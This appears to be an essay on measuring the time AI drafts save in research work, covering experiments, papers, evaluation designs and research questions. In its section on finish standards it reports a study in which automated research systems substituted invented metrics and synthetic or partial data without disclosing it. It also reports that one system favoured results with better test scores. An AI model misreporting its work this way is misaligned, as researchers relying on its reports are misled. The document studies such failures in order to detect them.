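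Time to merge often can't be measured for a research script, because no maintainer is waiting to review it. The nearest equivalent is the calendar time from asking the research question to having a checked answer, including time spent waiting for computers and people.

Some repairs that matter in a product are unnecessary in research code. METR's reviewers faulted patches for poor documentation and for adding too few tests of their own, even when the patches passed the tests, but nobody needs to fix those faults in a script that will run once. Checking that the script produces the right number, however, may take much longer than writing the missing documentation would have.

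### A finish standard for an experiment

An experiment could count as finished when it meets four conditions.

| Condition | How to check it | A fault it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| The code runs | Start from a clean copy and go from the raw data to the reported number | A file that exists only on one laptop |
| The analysis matches the stated question | Compare the data, the metric and the comparison with a sentence written before the draft arrived | An easier metric in place of the agreed one |
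| A second person reproduces the number | Have a colleague obtain it, within a tolerance agreed beforehand | A figure copied from an earlier run |
| Known failure checks pass | Run a short list of tests for mistakes common in the field | Test data among the training data |

A run used only to help decide what to try next may need to meet just the first and last conditions, but a result that other people will rely on needs to meet all four.

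The second condition matters because an AI system may answer a different question without disclosing it. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave two automated research systems, The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory, a task and two metrics for success. In 16 of 40 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported neither metric and used others, including some it had invented. Agent Laboratory sometimes replaced the supplied data with a subset or with synthetic data. The reason recorded in its logs was faster prototyping, but the change didn't appear in the finished papers.

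Luo and colleagues also used a check that other teams could adopt. They took a dataset with known labels and flipped 20% of the labels in the test set, the data held back for measuring a trained model. A model that has learned the true rule will be marked wrong on every flipped label, so it can score at most 80%. A higher score suggests that the model trained on the test set and memorised the wrong labels, or that the system used other data. With 20% or 30% of the labels flipped, four of The AI Scientist v2's 20 runs reported at least 97%. Luo and colleagues didn't find the kind of leak they were looking for, but the system had again used partial or synthetic data in these runs.

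The third condition needs a tolerance because training a model involves random choices, so two correct runs can give slightly different numbers. It is also hard to meet. *scicode-lint* cites a 2018 study by Victoria Stodden and colleagues that found a computational reproducibility rate of 26% for articles in *Science*.

None of the conditions requires a positive result. An experiment that finds no effect is finished if the finding is sound, and its draft may have saved as much time as one for an experiment that finds an effect. A team that counts only the experiments it reports will credit drafts for lucky results. Automated systems can have the same bias. When Luo and colleagues swapped the test scores of five candidate projects so that the project weakest in training had the best test score, The AI Scientist v2 chose that project 49% of the time, whereas it never did so without the swap.

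### The cost of running it again

Repairing an experiment may mean repeating it, which uses computers as well as people. The net-saving equation then needs two more terms:

> net value = w · (baseline time − human time with the draft) − p · (extra machine hours) − d · (extra delay)

Here *w* is the value of an hour of the researcher's time, *p* is the price of a machine hour, and *d* is the cost of getting the answer an hour later. "Extra" means beyond what the experiment would have needed without the draft. A rerun counts as human time only while someone is watching it or sitting idle.

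Suppose a researcher asks an AI system for a 120-line script that trains a model to classify medical notes. Doing the experiment by hand would take 300 minutes of work and one eight-hour run on eight graphics processors (GPUs). The draft runs, and the model scores 99%, which seems too good. After 44 minutes, the researcher finds that one line loads the whole dataset for training, including the test set. This error, called leakage, makes the score meaningless because the model is tested on examples it was trained on.

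Correcting the line takes a minute, but the model then has to train for another eight hours and the researcher has to redo the analysis. The table compares this with the case where ten more minutes of reading reveals the leak before the first run.

| Human minutes | Leak found after the run | Leak found before the run |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 15 | 15 |
| Reading the script | 25 | 35 |
| Analysing the false result | 40 | 0 |
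| Finding the leak | 44 | 0 (part of reading) |
| Changing the line | 1 | 1 |
| Restarting (5) and idle waiting (30) | 35 | 0 |
| Analysing the correct result | 40 | 40 |
| **Total** | **200** | **91** |
| **Saving against 300 minutes** | **100** | **209** |

Even with the late discovery, the draft saved 100 minutes of human time, but the rerun used 64 GPU-hours (8 × 8). If the researcher's time is worth $90 an hour and a GPU-hour costs $3, the draft saved $150 of work and the rerun cost $192, for a net loss of $42 before counting the delay. With the early discovery, the net gain was about $314.

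Edit distance is a poor guide to how long a fault takes to find, and it also leaves out the rerun. The researcher changed only one of 120 lines, so the edit distance is small even though the rerun took eight hours. Counting all eight hours as human time would overstate the effort, turning the 100-minute saving into a 350-minute loss, because most reruns happen overnight or while people do something else. The wait belongs in the delay term, which might be zero in an ordinary week and the largest term before a deadline.

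The extra ten minutes of reading would be wasted on a script without a leak. If the reading always finds any leak, it saves human time overall when more than about 8% of drafts have one. Counting the computing as well lowers the threshold to about 4%. The longer the run, the more worthwhile it is to read the script first or try it on a small sample of the data.

People working by hand make this mistake too. *scicode-lint* cites a count of 329 papers affected by leakage, across 17 fields. A fair baseline should therefore include the average time and compute lost to the researcher's own errors. If one in ten hand-written scripts had the same leak and the researcher found it just as late, the baseline would rise by 12 minutes and 6.4 GPU-hours.

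### Errors that nobody finds

The 99% score in that example was suspiciously high. If the leak had raised the score from 81% to 84%, the researcher might have reported it without investigating. The draft would then have taken 80 minutes of human time, and its recorded saving would have been 220 minutes instead of 100. An error that nobody finds adds nothing to the recorded fix-up effort, so a draft appears to save the most time when its error goes unnoticed and the reported result is wrong.

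A careless checker can therefore make a tool look more valuable. Suppose 20 of 100 drafts of such experiments have a serious flaw that takes 120 minutes to repair. One checker spends 60 minutes on each draft and finds 16 of the flaws. Another spends 10 minutes on each and finds 4.

| Average minutes per draft | Careful checker | Careless checker |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 300 | 300 |
| Prompting | 15 | 15 |
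| Checking | 60 | 10 |
| Repair | 19 | 5 |
| **Recorded saving** | **206** | **270** |
| Later cost of missed flaws, at 20 hours each | 48 | 192 |
| **Saving after later costs** | **158** | **78** |

The careless checker saves time overall only if a missed flaw eventually wastes less than about nine hours. In research it can easily waste more, because other people may design new experiments around the false result.

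A trial of people checking published research shows how time records can hide this difference. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a social science article, look for coding errors and suggest further analyses. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and some had to let ChatGPT do the work.

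| | Without AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |

The AI-assisted teams and the teams without AI were about equal in speed and success at reproducing the results, but the AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors, meaning those that could affect the article's claims. The events took place in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the gap is weak evidence about current models. But with any model, measuring only time and completed reproductions would not have revealed it.

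Ordinary peer review may also miss such errors. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. One was impressed that an AI reviewer had read the code, and admitted to not doing so regularly because it takes so long. Another said a human reviewer would not have opened the code where the AI reported a problem that, if real, would invalidate the paper's core data. Some of the scientists used another AI system to check the AI reviewers' claims about code, so their verdicts did not always rest on a person reading it.

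### Planting errors to test the checker

A team can estimate how many errors its checkers miss by planting known flaws in copies of real scripts. It mixes these copies with clean scripts, then counts how many planted flaws the checkers find and how many clean scripts they reject. The checkers shouldn't know which scripts contain planted flaws, and nobody should use the results those scripts produce.

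If a checker finds 14 of 20 planted flaws, its estimated detection rate is 70%. Suppose the same checker found 7 real flaws in 50 drafts. The drafts then probably contained about 10 (7/0.7), which means the checker missed about 3. If each missed flaw loses the team 20 hours, the average loss is 72 minutes per draft, which the team can subtract from its recorded saving. With only 20 planted flaws, though, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 48% to 85%, so the checker could have missed between 1 and 8 flaws.

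*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) reports a test of this kind on an AI system that writes its own analysis tools. The test used 65 planted defects, such as a flipped sign or degrees confused with radians, and 69 clean changes. Automated checks stopped 18 of the defects and would have let the other 47 into the code. An AI reviewer stopped 46 of those 47, and in 44 of those cases its stated reason was the planted defect.

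Depending on the model, reviewers caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects and rejected between 0 and 40 of the clean changes. The models that caught the most defects also rejected the most clean changes, and each rejection required another review and used up one of the five allowed submissions. Most of the objections to clean changes identified real weaknesses in the code or its tests, so some of that effort was useful.

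Accuracy also depends on what the checker can read. Luo and colleagues planted leaks in AI-run research projects and asked a language model to identify the affected projects. With only the finished paper, the model did no better than guessing. With the code and logs as well, it caught 83% of the leaks and wrongly flagged 22% of the clean projects.

Even that false-alarm rate creates a lot of extra work when leaks are rare. If 10 projects in 100 have a leak, the auditor flags about 8 of them and about 20 clean ones. Each alarm takes 15 minutes to investigate, so the team spends about 50 minutes per leak found. That is still less than the 120 minutes and 64 GPU-hours lost to the late discovery in the medical-notes example.

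Checkers seem to do worse on real errors than on planted ones. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* cites results for both.

| Errors | Checker | Errors found | False alarms on clean work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted in astrophysics code | AI reviewers, depending on the model | 66–98% | 0–58% |
| Leaks planted in AI-run projects | AI auditor with the paper only | 47% | 56% |
| Leaks planted in AI-run projects | AI auditor with paper, code and logs | 83% | 22% |
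| Planted in statistical scripts | AI reviewers | Almost all | 17–50% |
| Real mismatches between papers and their code | The best AI models tested | 47% | – |
| Real errors in social science studies | Teams without AI | About 22% | – |

The last figure comes from the trial by Brodeur and colleagues, in which some articles had errors already known from an earlier study. Teams missed 85% of these errors on average, and the adjusted results imply that teams working without AI missed about 78%. The rows involve different fields, models and time limits, so they do not prove that planted errors are easier to find. But someone who plants an error has to think of it first, and a checker may well think of it too, so a detection rate from planted errors is best treated as an upper limit. The astrophysics test reduced this problem by basing 11 of its defects on objections the AI reviewer had raised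 during real analyses.

### Replication and delayed audits

Independent replication can catch errors that nobody guessed in advance, but only if it is independent enough. Brodeur and colleagues counted a result as reproduced when a team ran the original code on the original data and got the published number. A coding error produces the same wrong number both times, which is how 94% of the teams without AI could reproduce the results while missing most of the known errors. Rerunning the code catches missing files and misreported numbers, but to catch a wrong formula, a second person has to write the analysis from the stated question without seeing the first version.

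Rewriting the code from scratch can take nearly as much work as the original, so a team will probably do it only for a sample or for its most important results. Even rerunning existing code takes time. The teams without AI took 82 minutes on average and had almost three members each, so a reproduction could take up to four hours of human time. They were new to the studies, and a close colleague might be faster. Brodeur and colleagues cite an average cost of about $365 to reproduce a study for a leading economics journal.

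With two independent checkers, a team can also estimate how many flaws both missed. If one finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they have found 16, which leaves about 4. The estimate is too low if some flaws are hard for everyone to see, and two copies of the same AI model are especially likely to miss the same flaws.

Delayed audits check for errors after the work has been in use. Chan and colleagues propose that AI companies randomly sample AI-generated research outputs, including analyses of experimental data and logs of how a training run was monitored. For each output, the company would record what review it received, any defects, their severity, and when they were found. These records could show whether outputs that got only a quick look have more defects than those that got a full review. Delayed audits are also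 the only one of the three remedies that shows the consequences of missed errors, because by then people have used the results.

The sample has to be random because people are more likely to re-examine a result that surprises them than one they hoped for. Chan and colleagues rate audits as the most laborious of their proposals for tracking oversight. Reviewers may disagree about what counts as a defect, much of the work will be written partly by people and partly by AI, and flaws in a scientific paper may emerge only long after publication. Existing quality checks may also catch typical human mistakes better than typical AI ones.

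Planting errors is the quickest way to learn how good a checker is, and a team can repeat the test whenever its model changes. Replication suits individual results that a lot depends on. Audits take months to produce useful results, but they are needed to estimate the effort of later correction realistically.

### Two models on one research task

Hidden errors are less of a problem when a computer can measure the result directly, as in METR's November 2026 pilot. Participants tried to speed up a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing model further on new data.

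In the pilot, people randomly assigned to Fable 5 took 4.4 hours to reach the level of performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because performance is the same in both cases, the comparison doesn't require anyone to judge how much a better result is worth.

The speed-up can look large even when the final results are close. Suppose the Opus 4.6 group had cut the script's running time from 60 minutes to 20 in eight hours, and the Fable 5 group had reached 20 minutes after 4.4 hours and 18 after eight. The speed-up would be 1.8 times, although the Fable 5 group's last 3.6 hours of work took only two more minutes off the running time. A team repeating the experiment should report both the speed-up and the difference in final running times.

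The pilot had no group without AI, so its result can't serve as the saving in the net-value equation. If people using Opus 4.6 do this task twice as fast as people without AI, people using Fable 5 would do it about 3.6 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 instead makes the task take 20% longer, the figure for Fable 5 would be only about 1.5.

The pilot also covers a single task, which gives quick numerical feedback. A change that slows the script shows up in the next run, but a leaked test set can go unnoticed for months, so the speed-up may be different for experiments whose results are hard to check. Active human time excludes most of the computing, so a team copying the design should record machine hours separately. It should also require the fine-tuned model to be as good as before, since the easiest way to speed up training is to do less of it. METR published the work as a research note, which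 gets less review than its research posts.

### A log sheet for one experiment

Most teams will learn more from logging their own experiments than from using a speed-up measured elsewhere. The sheet below uses activities similar to those Chan and colleagues suggest for tracking researchers' time. All its numbers are invented.

| Entry | Example (invented numbers) |
|---|---|
| **Before the draft arrives** | |
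| Question | Does training on worked solutions, instead of answers alone, improve a small model's arithmetic? |
| Finish standard | All four conditions; a colleague's result within 1 percentage point |
| Forecast without AI | 360 human minutes; one 3-hour run on 4 GPUs (12 GPU-hours) |
| **During the work** | |
| Prompting | 20 min |
| Reading code and logs | 45 min |
| Repairing code | 15 min |
| Starting and watching runs | 10 min |
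| Idle waiting | 20 min |
| Analysing results | 50 min |
| Colleague's reproduction | 40 min |
| **Total human time** | **200 min** |
| Full runs | 2 (24 GPU-hours, 12 more than forecast) |
| Calendar time | Monday 10:00 to Wednesday 15:00 |
| **Checks** | |
| Flaw found | The scoring code marked "12.0" wrong when the answer was "12"; found after the first run |
| Failure checks | No test questions in the training data; score near zero before training, as expected |
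| Provisional saving | 160 min (360 − 200) |
| **Audit after 60 days** | |
| Flaw found | One table used an old version of the data; 25 min to correct |
| **Saving after the audit** | **135 min, at a cost of 12 extra GPU-hours** |

The forecast has to include the time the colleague spends reproducing the result, because the experiment would have needed that step without AI too. The auditor's time belongs in a separate record if the audit exists only to measure the tool.

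A draft that the researcher abandons needs a sheet too, with the time spent on it entered as a loss.

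## Applying the measures to papers, evaluation designs and research questions

A colleague can check an experiment by reproducing its result, but no equivalent check exists for a paper's argument, a plan for testing an AI system or a choice of research question. Teams may therefore resort to comparing the draft's text with the final text, which can miss most of what the draft contributed.

Suppose a researcher asks a model for a project proposal and gets a page about training a new system to find errors in medical notes. The researcher rejects the proposal because training is too expensive, but builds a different project around one line that suggests using nurses' later corrections as labels. The retained fraction is 0%, although the new project's main idea came from the draft.

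The opposite happens when a draft of a paper contains a polished paragraph with the claim that an earlier method fails on long documents, although nobody has tried the method on them. The researcher leaves the paragraph alone because it reads well, so the retained fraction is 100%.

### Wording, content and direction

| Kind of value | What the draft supplies | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Sentences the author can use | Edit distance or retained fraction |
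| Content | Correct claims, arguments and sources, however phrased | Claims kept after someone has checked the sources |
| Direction | A choice of question, method or measure of success | Experts' willingness to pursue it, and a note of where the idea came from |

Edit distance is a fair measure of wording when the content is already settled, as when an author asks for a shorter version of a finished abstract. Even then, someone should check that the meaning hasn't changed. Torres (2026), in the newsletter *No. 024*, describes research from Princeton and the University of California San Diego in which AI edits meant only to correct grammar also changed what the essays said.

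A draft's research direction can save far more time than its wording. If the proposal would take three hours to write by hand, the draft's sentences can save at most three hours. If its suggestion to use the nurses' corrections spares the team 100 hours of labelling, the rejected draft saved more time than perfect wording could have.

A bad research direction can waste just as much time. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release, the model solved some software tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could solve. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. An accurate, well-written report on the wrong measure may need few edits, but the team still has to redo the research.

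### What follow-up messages can show

Another way to estimate repair work is to count how often people ask a model to clarify, check or revise its output. *Science at the Frontier*, a study for OpenAI by Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), counted these follow-ups in more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers. On average, the scientists followed up after about a third of requests.

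Automatic classifiers labelled the messages. According to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's researchers saw only the labels, not the messages or the answers. This protected the scientists' privacy, but 许 (2026) points out in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* that it also meant nobody could check the labels by hand. Modest labelling errors could matter. If a classifier recognised 90% of real follow-ups but also mislabelled 15% of the other cases as follow-ups, an observed rate of 33% would mean a true rate of about 24%.

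Within the same kind of task, scientists followed up more often when a request required more scientific expertise. Comparing within a task is sensible because, regardless of difficulty, programming may involve more back-and-forth than summarising. The pattern could mean that ChatGPT's answers are worse on expert questions, that scientists check those answers more carefully, or that a good answer to a hard question gives them more to ask about.

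A lack of follow-up is even harder to interpret. Scientists who don't reply may have been satisfied, may have used the answer without checking it, or may have given up on it. Some will have fixed the answer in their own documents, outside the chat log. A tool that gives only useless answers could have a very low follow-up rate, because its users would soon stop trying.

A team could separate these cases by picking one in twenty requests at random and asking the person at the end of the day whether they used the answer, whether they checked it, and how many minutes they spent fixing it outside the chat.

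OpenAI also surveyed 251 of the scientists. 许 reports that about 45% said having to check or correct answers limited the value of AI. They still estimated that they worked about 1.9 times as fast with AI at the same quality, and that coding would take nearly three times as long without it. Retrospective estimates like these tend to be too high, and the respondents had signed up for an AI plan.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports an average saving of nearly seven hours a week among more than 600 scientists surveyed by Google. The scientists also said they spent substantial time verifying AI output. A team that runs its own survey should say whether the hours saved are before or after subtracting the time spent on verification.

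### Counting the claims in a paper

For a paper, the unit of measurement should be the claim, a statement that could be true or false by itself. Before anyone edits the draft, one person lists its claims and marks the few that the paper depends on, such as the claim that nobody has tried the method before. While being timed, an editor then checks each claim against its source and records whether they kept, corrected or removed it. A reworded claim counts as kept if it means the same thing.

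The editor also counts the claims they had to add. *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, which the AI research institute Ai2 based on interviews with 17 scientists, gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to review the literature. The researcher has to check for claims that the cited papers don't support and for conflicting evidence that the system overlooked. Checking the draft's claims would not reveal the missing evidence, so the measured time should include a separate search for it.

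The table illustrates this with invented numbers for two AI drafts of a related-work section, the part of a paper that describes earlier research. Draft A is accurate but clumsy, so the editor rewrites most of its sentences. Draft B reads well but misreports several papers. Writing the section without AI would take 180 minutes.

| Invented example | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the draft | 400 | 400 |
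| Edit distance in words | 220 (55%) | 84 (21%) |
| Claims in the draft | 20 | 20 |
| Kept | 19 | 12 |
| Corrected | 1 | 5 |
| Removed | 0 | 3 |
| Claims added | 1 | 3 |
| Source checks | 45 min | 95 min |
| Prompting, reading and rewriting | 40 min | 30 min |
| **Total human time** | **85 min** | **125 min** |
| **Net saving** | **95 min** | **55 min** |

Draft B is better by edit distance, since the editor changed only 21% of it, but Draft A is better by the share of claims kept, at 95% compared with 60%. Draft B's corrections were small but slow, because the editor had to find and read the passage each one was based on. Draft A also had the larger net saving, although a draft with sound claims and very bad prose could take longer to fix than one with a few errors.

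A claim should count as kept only if someone has checked it, so the record needs a fourth category, "not checked". Otherwise, an editor who skimmed Draft B and changed nothing would appear to have kept 20 good claims, even though eight are wrong or unsupported.

The percentage of claims kept also depends on how people divide the text into claims. Suppose a sentence says that three studies found an improvement, but one of them did not. The editor has kept zero of one claim if the whole sentence counts as a claim, or two of three if each finding from each source counts separately. Two people should divide the same few pages independently and compare their counts before the team relies on the percentage.

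Even a careful count gives every claim the same weight, so it helps to mark the important claims in advance. A wrong date for an old paper takes a minute to correct, but if the claim that nobody has tried the method is false, the whole paper may have to change.

### Evaluation designs that nobody would use

An evaluation design is a plan for testing what an AI system can do or how it behaves. It specifies the tasks, the conditions and how to score the answers. As part of the November 2026 capability update by Kinniment and colleagues, METR asked models to design evaluations that it could use in its own research, and its staff scored the designs.

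Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that none was good enough for METR to use. These are different standards, because a design that nobody would run as written can still be useful if it contains a good task or a clever way of scoring.

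The staff rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while they had rated models a year earlier "clearly below the bar". If a design can be above the bar and still not be useful, the bar must be lower than what METR would need for its own work. The ratings therefore show progress among designs that weren't usable, which a count of usable designs would miss, but they can't be converted into hours.

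A score of zero is also weaker evidence when there are fewer designs. If staff find no usable designs among 20, the true rate of usable designs could still be as high as 14%, using a one-sided 95% limit. With 100 designs, the limit would be about 3%. Faisal notes that METR's update has few tasks that require judgement, which makes it hard to predict how quickly models will improve on such tasks.

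METR could have learned more about the value of the rejected designs by also asking staff how long it would take to make each one usable and how long it would take to write an equally good one from scratch. Suppose staff reject two designs for evaluations that would each take 20 hours to develop by hand. One has a sound task but a broken scoring rule, and would take 8 hours to fix. The other tests an ability that METR has no reason to measure, so repairing it wouldn't help. Both count as "not useful", but the first could save almost 12 hours.

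With those answers, a team can work out whether reading such drafts is worthwhile. Let p be the share of designs worth repairing, b the hours needed to develop one by hand, r the hours needed to repair a good one and t the hours needed to read any of them. Reading another design saves time on average if

> p · (b − r) > t

With b at 20 hours, r at 8 and t at half an hour, reading drafts saves time on average if more than about 4% of the designs are worth repairing. Reading could be worthwhile even if no design was usable as written. Programmers who rated failed code found a good share of it useful as a starting point, but the same may not be true of evaluation designs, whose flaws may lie in the basic idea.

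Since people predict repair times badly, the team should also have staff repair a few randomly chosen designs. They can time each repair until a pilot (a small trial run) gives interpretable results. The team needs to define "interpretable" before the pilot. For an evaluation of ability, it might require that scores are neither all near zero nor all near perfect, that two people scoring the same answers agree, and that models fail because they lack the ability being tested.

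In a hypothetical example, a researcher spends 10 minutes prompting an AI to draft an evaluation that tests whether models can spot a flaw in an experiment. The researcher reads the draft for 30 minutes and runs a pilot. Every model scores 0% because the instructions refer to a missing file, which takes 20 minutes to fix. In the second pilot, every model scores 100% because the file names reveal the answers, which takes another 45 minutes to fix. Scores in the third pilot range from 35% to 70%, and the researcher spends an hour reading failed answers to confirm that the models missed the flaws. The researcher's time totals 165 minutes, so the draft saved 435 minutes if the evaluation would have taken ten hours by hand.

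An evaluation can work as designed and still measure something nobody needs to know. Before the pilot, the person who requested the evaluation should write down what they would do after a high score and what they would do after a low one. If they would do the same thing either way, the evaluation needs to measure something else, because improving the scoring won't make it useful.

### Whether a research question is worth pursuing

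A research question is often one sentence long, so the number of words changed is almost useless as a measure of the effort needed to fix it. Changing "Do larger models make fewer errors?" to "Do larger models make different errors?" replaces one word but leads to a different project.

Scientists often ask AI to propose what to investigate when they are exploring. Liao and colleagues found that when scientists are developing a specific question, they typically supply the idea and ask AI to refine or evaluate it. According to 智东西, scientists asked ChatGPT to improve an existing idea in about 36% of messages about ideas, brought a specific question in 35%, and asked it to propose research questions in 23%. Liao told *Nature* that it is unknown how many of the ideas end up in published papers. A researcher can make this easier to trace by saving the question as it stood before and after the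 conversation, with a line on what prompted the change.

A team can have experts judge research questions without knowing where they came from. The team mixes AI-written questions with questions from researchers, and one person puts them all in the same format without improving them. Each expert then says whether they would spend a month of their own time on a question as written, whether they would do so after changing it, and what they would change. The table gives invented results for 80 questions.

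| Invented example | 40 AI questions | 40 researchers' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Would pursue as written | 2 (5%) | 6 (15%) |
| Would pursue after a change | 10 (25%) | 12 (30%) |
| Would not pursue | 28 (70%) | 22 (55%) |

As written, the AI questions were a third as likely to interest an expert as the researchers' questions. With changes allowed, they were two-thirds as likely (30% compared with 45%). Experts turn down most good questions too, if only because they have other plans, so the researchers' questions are needed for comparison.

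The value of an AI-drafted research question also depends on what the expert changes. If the expert replaces the measure and the comparison and keeps only the topic, the AI contributed little. A second expert can compare the original and revised questions to identify which parts remain.

Rating questions one at a time can't show whether they are too similar, because ten versions of one good question might all get high marks. Elisabeth Bik, a research-integrity consultant, warns in 许's article that using AI for ideas may concentrate research on the same popular topics. The scientists in Google's survey reported a tendency toward safer questions. The experts should therefore also group similar questions and count the groups.

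One more good question may have little value. According to Codreanu and colleagues, scientists report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. A laboratory that already has two years of promising experiments to run gains nothing from a longer list, although it might gain from replacing a mediocre question with a better one. The team should therefore ask after six months which questions people worked on and what they dropped to make time.

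### When the draft makes the final version worse

The net-saving equation compares two ways of reaching the same finish standard. But a person who starts from a draft may produce something worse than they would have written alone, even if both versions meet the standard. This can happen through anchoring, the psychological tendency for later judgements to stay close to a starting point. An editor who gets a related-work section organised by date may correct every sentence without noticing that organising it by method would have revealed a gap in the research.

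Experiments outside AI show that examples can have this effect. In *Design Fixation* (1991), David Jansson and Steven Smith gave some engineering designers an example solution before they began. These designers' work shared more features with the example, including flaws, than the work of people who had not seen it.

There is also evidence that AI help can make a final answer worse. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. Consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it. In the trial by Brodeur and colleagues, AI-assisted teams also found fewer major errors than teams working without AI.

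Neither AI experiment isolates anchoring, since the participants may have trusted the model or spent time on prompting instead of thinking. Both used models that are now far out of date. Better drafts could reduce the harm by giving people a better starting point, or increase it by giving them less reason to look for alternatives.

A team can test for anchoring by deliberately weakening a draft. Suppose 120 people write a short review of the same evidence. Forty start from scratch, 40 edit a draft that includes the strongest opposing study, and 40 edit the same draft without that study. Everyone has access to the same sources.

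| Starting point | People | Final versions that discuss the opposing study |
|---|---|---|
| Blank page | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| Draft that includes the study | 40 | 36 (90%) |
| Draft that omits the study | 40 | 10 (25%) |

Only the starting draft differed, so it caused the gap of 65 percentage points. The incomplete draft made the final reviews worse than starting from a blank page, and the complete draft made them better. Whether AI drafts are harmful overall would then depend on how often they omit something important.

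To compare overall quality, the team can give everyone the same active time, as METR did in its pilot with a training script, and have blinded graders score the final versions. People who finish editing early can use the remaining time to improve their work, so the scores reflect both the time the draft saved and any harm it did. Graders disagree far more about a paper's quality than about a script's running time, so each paper needs several graders.

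If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, such a trial needs about 63 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. At eight hours per person, that is about 1,000 hours of work. A one-page outline that takes an hour would be more practical. The trial would usually need fewer people if each person wrote one outline with a draft and another without, on different topics and in random order.

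The same trial could test whether spending ten minutes on an outline before opening the AI draft is a useful precaution. If people who do this produce better final versions in the same total time, those ten minutes should count as part of the effort of using the draft.
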